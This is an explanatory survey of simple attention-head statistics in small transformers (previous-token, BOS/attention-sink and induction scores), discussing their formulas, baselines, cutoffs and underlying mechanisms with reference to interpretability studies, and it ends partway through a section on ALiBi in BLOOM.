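# Describing attention heads by simple scores: previous-token, BOS, entropy and induction measures in small transformers

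## Attention heads and the statistics used to describe them

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. A small model has a few dozen heads, and a large one can have more than a thousand. Training sets each head's weights without assigning it a role, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it does. They often start by computing a few numbers from where each head attends. These numbers serve as a fingerprint for comparing heads within one model or across several. It is harder to determine how much a fingerprint reveals about a head's contribution to the model's predictions. Researchers have studied this by removing heads and by retraining models.

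### What a head computes

The model first turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every head reads from and adds to. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, blocks of neurons that process each position separately and add their results to the same stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the heads of a layer as independent parts whose outputs add up. The usual description stacks the outputs of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. The two descriptions are equivalent, because cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head adds to the stream.

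Let x[i] be the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query q[i] = W_Q x[i], a key k[i] = W_K x[i] and a value v[i] = W_V x[i]. In a typical small model x[i] has 768 entries, while the query, key and value have 64 each. The dot product of q[i] with k[j] measures how well position j matches what position i is looking for, and the softmax function converts these matches into shares:

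A[i,j] = exp(q[i]·k[j]) / Σ exp(q[i]·k[l]), with the sum over l from 0 to i.

(Implementations usually divide the dot products by the square root of the key's dimension first, which doesn't affect the argument.) The sum stops at i because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This prevents the model from seeing the next token while it learns to predict it. The matrix A is the head's attention pattern, where A[i,j] is the share of attention that query position i gives to key position j.

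Every row sums to 1. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so the first row holds a single weight of 1 in every head. A head must also assign its full weight when no token matches, and Elhage and colleagues observed heads that use certain tokens as a resting position in that case. The softmax depends only on differences between dot products. A key whose dot product is 3.75 higher than another's receives more than 40 times its weight, so modest differences in match can produce very lopsided rows.

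The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Written in one line, the vector it adds to the residual stream at position i is

out[i] = Σ A[i,j] W_O W_V x[j], with the sum over j from 0 to i.

W_Q and W_K affect the output only through A, and they enter A only as the product W_Qᵀ W_K. This product is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it has attended. To illustrate the split, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model with attention layers but no MLPs, recording every attention pattern, then running the model again with the patterns frozen at their recorded values. Apart from layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity of attention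 is in the patterns.

In any layer after the first, the vectors x[i] and x[j] already include the outputs of heads in earlier layers, so a head's attention pattern can depend on those outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition when an earlier head's output enters through the keys.

### From a pattern to a score

A behavioural score condenses a pattern into one number. The researcher chooses some inputs, runs the model on them and records A for each head, selects the entries that correspond to a behaviour, and averages them over positions and inputs. If S is the set of selected pairs (i,j) and |S| is their number, the score on one input is

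score = (1/|S|) Σ A[i,j], with the sum over the pairs in S.

For the previous-token score, S contains the pairs (i, i−1), which lie just below the diagonal of the matrix. The BOS score uses the first column, which corresponds to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The induction score uses the pairs that link a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Attention entropy uses every weight in a row rather than only selected pairs.

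The choices made at each step can change the score. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured previous-token attention on text from the training distribution but tested for induction on repeated random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help. They also mistakenly omitted the start-of-sequence token from their copying test, and warned that some heads that match repeated text in real data would score anomalously low without it. Averaging also loses information. A head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.5 everywhere gets the same score as one that gives it 1 at half the positions and 0 at the others.

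A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. At position i, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each key a weight of 1/(i+1). A weight of 0.1 is therefore below the even share at position 5 but about twenty times the even share at position 200.

In an invented example, the sequence is BOS A B C A B C, with positions numbered from 0 to 6. The second B is at position 5, so the mask lets it attend to six keys, at positions 0 to 5. Three heads, P, I and S, distribute their attention from that position as follows.

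| Head | BOS (0) | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The previous token is the A at position 4, so the previous-token entry is A[5,4], which is 0.85 for head P, 0.02 for head I and 0.01 for head S. The BOS entry, A[5,0], is 0.05 for P, 0.20 for I and 0.94 for S. The induction entry is A[5,3], because the earlier B is at position 2 and the token after it is the C at position 3. This entry is 0.02 for P, 0.70 for I and 0.01 for S. An even spread would give every key 0.17, so head I's 0.20 on BOS is unremarkable here, though it would be large at position 500.

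The three entries fall on different positions only because the repeated block is long enough. In the sequence BOS A B A B, the A at position 3 comes both right after the first B and right before the second, so a pure previous-token head would get a perfect induction entry.

The table also doesn't show what the OV circuit does. With these same attention weights, head I could raise or lower the probability that the model predicts C after the second B, or write something that affects the prediction only through a later layer.

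### From BERT to induction heads

Researchers looked at attention patterns before they scored them. Elhage and colleagues trace the practice to visualisations that Llion Jones made in 2017. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) catalogued the 144 heads of BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and is trained to fill in hidden words. BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards.

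Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random segments of up to 128 tokens from Wikipedia and averaged the attention of each head. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Most heads put little attention on the current token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a piece of text. It occurs twice in a segment, so an even spread over 128 tokens would give it about 1/64 of the attention. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. They also computed each head's average entropy and found that some heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly.

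Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads track grammar. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation, and compared its accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4% and the fixed rule 70.2%. Calling that head a "noun-modifier head" would be hard to defend on this result, because a head that always attended one word to the right would do almost as well. No single head did well at syntax overall. The best reached 34.5%, against 26.3% for always picking the next word.

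In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues published *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a study of specialised heads and of pruning the others. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues cited it and the BERT catalogue when they wrote that previous-token heads seem to be widely accepted as forming across many transformer language models. They added that researchers often assume this sort of universality implicitly.

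Earlier catalogues had described patterns, but in 2021 Elhage and colleagues tried to explain how a model computes its output from its weights. They studied models that predict the next token and have at most two layers and no MLPs. In a two-layer model they found heads that they named induction heads, and a mechanism that connects heads P and I of the example. A first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and copies information about it forward, so after that layer position 3 holds both C and information about the B before it. A second-layer head builds its keys from this copied information, so the query from the second B matches position 3, and the head copies C into the prediction. If the current token has not occurred before, the second-layer head attends to the first token of the sequence.

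Heads P and I can therefore be two halves of one mechanism, even though neither head's scores show it. Elhage and colleagues use this case to argue that attention patterns can both inform and mislead. An induction head's pattern explains many predictions, but anyone who ignored the composition would misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

Olsson and colleagues extended the work to larger models with MLPs, whose weights are much more complicated to analyse, so they returned to studying behaviour. They defined induction heads by what heads do on repeated random tokens and computed three scores for each head, averaging each over ten examples. The scores for previous-token attention and prefix matching (their name for the attention side of induction) depend on the QK circuit, while the copying score depends on the OV circuit. In small attention-only models, they compared the prefix-matching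 and copying scores with measures computed directly from the weights and found that they correlate well. This check does not extend to models with MLPs.

### Why the evidence comes from small models

In a small model, a researcher can inspect every head. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically have 12 heads per layer, or 24 in a two-layer model. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have one to six layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 12 to 72, and only some have MLPs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. Earlier work on that model had identified two previous-token heads, one current-token head and two induction heads, leaving 11 heads outside those three types. Among publicly released models, researchers usually study GPT-2 small, which, like BERT-base, has 12 layers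 of 12 heads, and the smaller members of the Pythia family.

Small models also take little compute to retrain. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of their model, with different starting weights and a different order of training batches, to see whether the same structure would return. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, compared with 14 or 15 of each larger one, so they could follow the scores as they changed. But they trained each of their 34 models only once, so their data are more useful for studying development than variation between runs.

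Compute matters most for ablation, which means removing or replacing a head's contribution and measuring what changes. A full survey repeats this for every head, and Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such ablations, evaluating each on 10,000 examples. They estimate that the compute needed for a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, assuming the number of heads grows with the cube root of model size. The dimensions they list for their larger models, on which they ran no ablations, imply a steeper rise. Between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, a thousandfold increase, the number of heads grows fiftyfold, from 32 to 1,600, whereas a cube root would give tenfold growth.

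Small attention-only models are convenient, but they leave out much of what a normal transformer contains. Elhage and colleagues point out that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that many heads interact with them. The same score can also have a different cause in another model. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second way of building induction heads, which their own small models cannot use because they keep no positional information in the residual stream. In this second mechanism, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one. A head built this way could match head I's row exactly without a previous-token head.

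## Attention to the previous token

The previous-token score measures how much of its attention a head gives to the token just before the current one. For a sequence of n tokens, numbered from 0 to n−1, the formula is

previous-token score = (1/(n−1)) Σ A[i,i−1], with the sum over i from 1 to n−1.

The sum starts at 1 because position 0 has no previous token. At position 1, the previous token is the first token of the sequence, so A[1,0] also counts towards the BOS score. A score near 1 means that the head puts almost all its weight on the previous token at almost every position. Such a head can pass information about each token to the next position, which is its role in induction. A middling score does not identify a single pattern, because many different patterns can produce it.

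### How researchers measure it

Olsson and colleagues averaged over ordinary text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) scored the heads of GPT-2 small on random tokens in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used random tokens in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which follows a two-layer attention-only model through training, but they took only one entry from each sequence.

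| Study | Input | Entries averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Ten examples of text from the training distribution | Every position |
| Wang, Variengien and colleagues | 100 random tokens, then the same 100 again | Every position |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 10,000 sequences of BOS and random tokens, 16 to 64 tokens long | Last position only |

Scores from these set-ups aren't directly comparable. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.025 over 200 tokens, but at the last position of the shorter sequences it would give the previous token between 1/64 and 1/16. Using only the last position helps because each entry comes from a separate sequence, and the varying lengths prevent a head from scoring well by always attending to one fixed position. But the model of Hoogland and colleagues has a context of 1,024 tokens, and a head that stopped attending to the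 previous token after the first hundred tokens would still get a high score.

On random tokens, the highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small are 4.11 and 2.2 (head 11 of layer 4 and head 2 of layer 2, counting from 0). Wang, Variengien and colleagues had also found these two heads using path patching, which replaces a head's output along one route through the model with its output on a sentence containing other names, then measures how much the model's prediction worsens. Among the routes into the keys of the induction heads, those from 4.11 and 2.2 had the largest effect. The agreement is good evidence because the score measures where a head attends, while path patching measures the effect of its output.

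The number of previous-token heads in a model depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed the scores for GPT-2 small and gave the label to every head in the top ten that didn't already have another label. They also compared weights directly, measuring how much the directions an earlier head writes to overlap with those a later head's keys read from. The overlap with induction heads was high for heads 4.11 and 5.6, the second of which was not in the original pair. This comparison requires no input text, so it doesn't share the score's weaknesses.

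### How a head attends one step back

A head can't attend to the previous token based on content alone. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* by considering a sequence of identical tokens. Without positional information, all the keys are identical, so the dot products are equal and the head must spread its attention evenly. A previous-token head therefore needs positional information, which models provide in different ways.

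The simplest case is a model that learns a vector for each position. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, an undated post, examines a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens software library. The previous-token head is head 0.3, in the first layer, so it can't use the output of any earlier head. The post compares runs with only position vectors, only token vectors, and both, averaging over random tokens. At position 8, the head puts nearly all its attention on position 7 when given only position vectors, and all of it on BOS when given only token vectors. With both, it divides its attention mainly between BOS and position 7, and gives about 0.07 each to positions 6 and 8. Leaving BOS out of the input would therefore probably raise the head's previous-token score.

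Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small seem to get their more precise position information from the causal mask, rather than by matching the learned vector for position i with the one for i−1. Averaging the model's 1,024 position vectors in groups of ten makes the vectors within each group identical, yet the attention patterns of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 barely change. The mask can provide position information because some early heads attend roughly evenly to all the tokens it leaves visible. These heads average over one more token at each position, so what they write to the residual stream changes gradually with position.

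Head 2.2 uses this gradual signal indirectly. Its dot products with nearby keys increase towards later positions. The mask removes all future tokens, which would leave the current token with the highest value. But the head also gives a low dot product to any token that matches the current one, including itself, so the previous token has the highest value instead. As an invented example, suppose that each step back lowers the dot product by 1 and that matching the current token lowers it by 3. In a long sequence, the previous token then gets 0.58 of the attention, the token before it 0.21 and the current token 0.08.

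This mechanism fails when a token occurs twice in a row. The previous token then matches the current one and gets the same penalty, so in the example the head would attend mainly two steps back. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 almost never repeat immediately, so this failure does not affect the random-token score.

In head 4.11, the previous token outweighs its competitors by about a hundred to one, compared with two to one in head 3.3. Its dot products peak at the previous token, apparently because it combines information that six less precise heads in layers 1 to 3 have written. Blurring the positional signal just before 4.11 does little damage to its pattern, while the same blurring just before head 2.2 ruins that head's pattern. However, preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 does disrupt the pattern of 4.11. This account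 is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes mostly from attention patterns on individual prompts.

Many later models, including the Pythia family, use rotary encodings instead of position vectors. A rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The dot product depends on the angle between query and key, so it depends on the distance between the two tokens. A head can exploit this by learning queries that equal its keys except for a rotation of one step. If c is the product of the lengths of the two vectors in a pair and g is the pair's speed, the pair contributes

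c · cos(g(i−1−j))

to the dot product of query i with key j. This is largest at j = i−1. With g = 1 and c = 10, the contribution is 10 for the previous token and 5.4 for the current one, which gives the previous token about 100 times as much weight (leaving aside the usual scaling). At the slowest speed the two contributions are practically equal. One fast pair isn't enough, though, because a cosine repeats. Six tokens before the previous one, the fastest pair has almost completed a full turn and contributes 9.6. Pairs with slightly different speeds are out of step by then, so using several of them suppresses the false match.

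Barbero and colleagues proved that such a head can be as sharp as desired for any fixed maximum length, and found heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble the construction. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stand out for their use of the fast pairs. One attends to the previous token and the other to the current token. Most heads rely on the slow pairs, which are less affected by distance. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these findings. The proof also applies to the smaller Pythia models, but the observations may not, because Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are far larger.

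Heads in any of these models could have the same previous-token score, so we can't tell from the score which mechanism a head uses or whether it depends on other heads to find its target.

### Other patterns that raise the score

Attending to the previous token is useful in natural text because models split many words into several tokens, and predicting the next piece of a word often requires the earlier ones. The model of Hoogland and colleagues has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux". To predict "ux", it has to combine the current token, "in", with the "L" before it. Between training steps 900 and 6,500, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens, and some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token.

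A head that attends one step back only when the current token continues a word would score about 0.3 on natural text if three tokens in ten did so. Random tokens can distinguish it from a weak but general previous-token head, because neighbouring random tokens hardly ever form a word. The score of a head that responds to familiar pairs should drop to almost nothing, while a positional head should keep its score. Hoogland and colleagues measured the increase in their first-layer heads on random tokens, so familiar pairs can't fully explain it.

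The random-token control isn't perfect. Many tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are fragments that lack the leading space of a new word. A head that looks back whenever the current token is a fragment, whatever comes before it, would still do so on random tokens. Computing the average separately for tokens with and without a leading space would reveal such a head.

A head can also earn a moderate score by attending to the general neighbourhood. Suppose that a head gives 0.2 to each of the five nearest tokens, including the current one. At position 200 this is 40 times the even share, although the head doesn't favour the previous token over its neighbours. Comparing neighbouring offsets exposes the pattern. The score at offset k is

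score(k) = (1/(n−k)) Σ A[i,i−k], with the sum over i from k to n−1,

and the previous-token score is the case k = 1. A previous-token head has a peak at k = 1, whereas the broad head has the same score from k = 0 to k = 4.

In the two-layer model in *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, one first-layer head attends mostly two tokens back. With position vectors alone, it gives about 0.59 to that token, 0.28 to the previous one and 0.10 to the token three back. Adding the token vectors smooths the peak until the head computes something like a weighted average of the last five tokens. From the 0.28 alone, it could look like a weak previous-token head, because uniform attention at position 8 would give each token 0.11. Comparing the scores at k = 1 and k = 2 shows that its main target is the token two back.

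A low peak at k = 1 is weak evidence that a head is a previous-token head, because the size of the margin over other offsets matters more than which offset ranks first. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads give more average attention to the previous token than to the token at any other offset, but few concentrate on it as strongly as head 4.11 does.

Selectivity expresses this margin as the attention to a target divided by a baseline for other positions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies one head with very high previous-token selectivity in each of three models: 81,792 for head 3.2 of Pythia 160M, 23,634 for head 5.2 of Pythia 410M, and 27,776 for head 6.9 of a 124-million-parameter model. None of these heads is in the first layer, even though rotary encodings would let a first-layer head in either Pythia model attend to the previous token on its own.

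These ratios are easy to misread. If the baseline is the average over all other keys, the broad head with 0.2 on each of five tokens has a selectivity of 50 at position 200, because most of the other 200 keys get no attention. If the baseline is the strongest neighbouring offset, its selectivity is 1. When nearly all the attention is on the previous token, small changes in attention produce large changes in the ratio. With the average baseline at the same position, a weight of 0.992 on the previous token gives a selectivity of about 25,000, and 0.998 gives about 100,000. The threefold gap between the two Pythia heads could therefore reflect a difference of less than 0.01 in their previous-token scores.

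The standard deviation of the individual entries A[i,i−1] distinguishes a head that always gives the previous token half its attention from one that gives it full attention at half the positions and none elsewhere. It is 0 for the first head and 0.5 for the second. Using random tokens or comparing neighbouring offsets does not distinguish them. More generally, if a head gives the previous token full attention at a fraction p of positions and none elsewhere, these entries have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

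Barbero and colleagues describe such a part-time head in Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, as it is for the m in "I'm", the head attends to it. Otherwise the head attends to BOS. In a text where one token in twenty follows an apostrophe, this head would have a previous-token score of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The large spread would give a researcher reason to check where the few large entries occur. From the low mean alone, they might conclude that the head has nothing to do with the previous token.

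The spread has to be computed from individual attention entries, before averaging over sequences, because averaging can hide variation between sequences. For example, the average attention of head 0.3 in the two-layer model, taken over many random sequences, is divided between BOS and the previous token. The head could be dividing its attention in every sequence, or attending to BOS in some sequences and to the previous token in others.

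## Attention to the beginning-of-sequence token

The BOS score measures how much attention a head gives to position 0, where many models place a beginning-of-sequence token. For a sequence of n tokens, the formula is

BOS score = (1/n) Σ A[i,0], with the sum over i from 0 to n−1.

A high score means that the head attends mostly to the start of the sequence, whatever comes later. The BOS token is the same in every text, so it carries no information about any particular one, yet in many large models most heads score highly. Researchers call a position that attracts this much attention an attention sink. They often take a high score as a sign that the head is idle, and many heads are idle on many inputs, but removing them may still harm the model's performance.

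### Baselines and cutoffs

The baseline for this score is fairly high because early positions have few keys. The first row always contributes 1, so the score can't fall below 1/n. A head that spread its attention evenly would score the average of 1/(i+1), which is about 0.042 over 128 positions, more than five times 1/128. The same head would score 0.074 over 64 positions and 0.007 over 1,024, so short sequences give higher scores even when the head still attends evenly.

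Leaving out the early rows removes most of the inflation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) averages only over queries in the second half of the sequence. With 128 positions, this lowers the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly from 0.042 to 0.011.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe a whole model by the share of its heads whose BOS score exceeds a cutoff. They use a cutoff of 0.3 on sequences of 64 tokens and call the result the sink metric; other researchers call it the sink rate. The rate tends to fall as sequences get longer, especially with a high cutoff, so models should only be compared at the same sequence length. Gu and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose the best cutoff. They found sinks even in Pythia 14M, one of the smallest public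 language models.

### Why heads attend to the first position

The most common explanation is that attending to BOS lets a head do nothing when it finds no match, even though its attention weights must sum to 1. If the OV circuit maps the BOS token to a very small vector, a head that puts 0.95 of its attention on BOS adds little to the residual stream. Clark and colleagues had suggested something similar for BERT's separator token.

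Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured how much attention the last token of a 4,096-token sequence gives to the first. The average over 256 sequences was often more than half in all but the two lowest layers, whereas an even share would be about 0.0002. They also found that removing the initial tokens badly damages the model's predictions, and traced this to the denominator of the softmax. If BOS receives 0.8 of the attention in a row, removing it multiplies every remaining weight by five, so a head that had added almost nothing now adds a large vector built from tokens it had barely attended to.

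Gu and colleagues tested the role of the softmax by training small models with altered attention. Their standard model has 80 heads and a sink rate of 18%. In one variant, they gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The extra key became a sink for 73% of heads, the first token stopped being a sink, and the model's loss (its prediction error) hardly changed. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token. The heads therefore put spare attention where it affects the output least.

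In another variant, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately and doesn't force a row to sum to 1. The sink rate dropped to 0.4%. It rose to 30% when they kept the sigmoid but rescaled each row to sum to 1. In a larger model with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the rate from 45% to 2.5%, though its loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07). This is strong evidence that sinks arise at least partly because the weights have to sum to 1.

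The no-op explanation leaves open why it would be useful for so many heads to do nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every head averages information from several positions, and repeating this over many layers makes the vectors at different positions increasingly alike. Attention to BOS slows this. On this account, sinks should be stronger in models with longer contexts and more layers.

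Their evidence on context length is good. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Models with 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, while those with long contexts had many, and all reached a similar loss. The evidence on size is weaker. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a BOS score above 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion, but Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

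Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they left out the BOS token. This fits their account, but a model always trained with BOS may malfunction without it for other reasons.

The over-mixing account concerns the whole model, so it is compatible with the no-op explanation, which concerns a single head. It is also compatible with the sigmoid result, because a sigmoid head can limit mixing by lowering all its weights at once.

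A further question is why the sink usually forms at position 0. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) trace this to the causal mask. Before training, attention is nearly uniform, so a head's output at position i is roughly the average of i+1 unrelated values. If each value has variance σ², the average has variance

σ²/(i+1).

Position 0 keeps the full variance, position 1 has half of it, and position 99 has a hundredth. So the first token is an outlier before the model has learned anything, and training could build on this difference.

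To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained models with head outputs rescaled to equalise the variance. Multiplying the output at position i by √((i+1)/T), where T is the context length of 2,048, reduced the sink rate, measured with a cutoff of 0.25, to almost zero. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed, at 21.0 against 21.3 on one test set and 30.5 against 30.4 on another. Multiplying by √(i+1) instead lowered the rate but did not eliminate sinks.

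The second result counts against the claim that unequal variance alone causes sinks. Both versions equalise the variance equally well and differ only by a constant factor of about 45, so both should have removed the sinks if the claim were true. The overall size of the head outputs probably matters too. Gu and colleagues also found that when they placed the same token at the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink formed there instead of at position 0.

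### The BOS token and position 0

The score can't distinguish attention to the BOS token from attention to the first position, because the two normally coincide. Ran-Milo and colleagues separated them in GPT-2 small, using sequences of 40 tokens and averaging over all heads in layers 4 to 11 (counting from 1). The average attention to the first position was 0.563. It was 0.561 when they set the first token's vector to zero, but fell to 0.017 when they replaced the first position vector with the second, below the 0.034 that evenly spread attention would give. In this model, the attention sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the token.

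They also worked out how the model directs attention to position 0. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query in a head. The first MLP layer turns the position-0 vector into one with a few very large entries, and the keys that later heads compute from it point in nearly the same direction as the bias. Every query therefore has a large dot product with the key at position 0, whatever its token. Removing the query biases lowered the average attention on position 0 to 0.251. Swapping the MLP's processed position signals between the first two positions lowered it to 0.035, while swapping the raw position vectors later in the model had almost no effect.

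This mechanism can't be universal, because many models with sinks have no query biases or position vectors. In these models, the token itself can matter. When Gu and colleagues filled whole sequences with copies of a single token, sinks disappeared in Mistral 7B and in Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL still had one. The Mistral and Llama models use rotary encodings, so identical tokens produce identical vectors at every position, including the first. GPT-2 XL adds position vectors, so its first position still differs from the rest. With random tokens, which researchers use for many other scores, sinks remained common in all four models.

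Training also determines whether a model needs a BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token at the start of every sequence, then tested each model on input with and without the token.

| Training | Test input | Heads scoring above 0.3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed BOS | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| No fixed BOS | BOS, then text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
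| Fixed BOS | BOS, then text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Fixed BOS | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |

In the first model, the sink forms on whatever token comes first. In the second, it forms only on BOS, and omitting BOS ruins both the predictions and the BOS scores. It would also distort the other scores, because the attention that BOS normally receives has to go to other tokens. A published BOS score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the input began with a BOS token and whether the model was trained with one.

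### When and where sinks form

Sinks develop during training. In Gu and colleagues' small models, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. Raising the weight decay, which penalises large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the final sink rate from 18% to 41%. With too little training data, no sinks formed.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three larger models through training: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The work is a single-author preprint with one training run per model. Xu computed each head's selectivity for six targets, including the first token, the previous token and the induction target, then classified the head by the target with the highest selectivity, provided that it exceeded 30.

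| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final share of BOS heads | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| Tokens seen at three or more induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens seen at 10% BOS heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens seen at 50% BOS heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. This compares when the first three induction heads appear with when half of all heads are BOS heads, which is a much higher threshold. With a 10% threshold for BOS heads, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two. Nine of OLMoE's 256 heads (3.5%) were already BOS heads at its earliest snapshot. The delay is clearer in OLMo, where the share of BOS heads was zero at 52 billion tokens, 7.4% at 117 billion and 70.3% at the next snapshot.

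Snapshots can also miss a sink that is still developing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a study of Pythia models, considers a rule that counts a head as a sink if every query attends most to position 0. Because this rule misses developing sinks, the study instead classes a head as a sink if attention to position 0 increases for every query between two snapshots.

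Xu found no BOS heads in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any snapshot, and calls their absence a property of the architecture. In Pythia 1B, the same was true of layers 2 and 3. The first sinks in that model appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, so they didn't spread upwards from the lowest layers.

The floor depends partly on the definition of a BOS head. Xu's sequences have 256 tokens. If the baseline is the average weight on the other 255 keys, a selectivity of 30 corresponds to a weight of about 0.105 on the first token. A head that gave the first token 0.10 would fall below the cutoff, even though that is about 26 times an even share of 1/256. Assigning each head to a single class can also exclude heads with larger weights on the first token. For example, a head that gave 0.4 to the first token and 0.5 to the previous one would count as a previous-token head.

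First-layer heads in other models do attend to BOS. Head 0.3 of the two-layer model in the previous section divides its attention between BOS and the previous token, and the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to BOS by default. Both can recognise BOS because it always has the same token vector. Xu describes the test sequences as filler and random tokens. If an ordinary token occupied position 0, a first-layer head in a model with rotary encodings could not reliably recognise it, because neither the token's vector nor its distance from the query identifies the start of a sequence. The zero in layer 0 could then result from the input.

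This argument doesn't explain layer 1. By then, the first layer has mixed information into every position except the first, so a head could in principle tell position 0 apart. Xiao and colleagues' measurements also support a real difference between the lowest layers and the rest, because they compare average attention without a cutoff. It is reasonable to expect few strong sinks in the lowest layers, but confirming a strict limit at layer 2 would require a test with a real BOS token and the raw weights.

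### Diagnosing collapsed heads in BLOOM

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) uses the BOS score to diagnose what Schallon regards as a defect. For each head in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, he computed the BOS score, which he calls BOS mass, and the average entropy of the attention rows. He classes heads with a BOS score of up to 0.50 as healthy, those between 0.50 and 0.95 as BOS sinks, and those above 0.95, with entropy near zero, as dead. Collapsed heads make up 31% to 44% of the heads in each model and mostly have higher index numbers.

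Schallon defends the cutoff of 0.50 by saying that few heads have intermediate scores, and that 0.40 or 0.60 would therefore give nearly the same classification. But the 18 scores he lists for head 5 in layers 5 to 22 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model all lie between 0.166 and 0.666. At least four of these heads, with scores from 0.483 to 0.535, would be classified differently at cutoffs of 0.40 and 0.60.

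He attributes the collapse to ALiBi, the method by which BLOOM represents position. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each dot product in proportion to the distance between query and key, and each head has its own slope. For head h of H, the slope is

2^(−8(h+1)/H).

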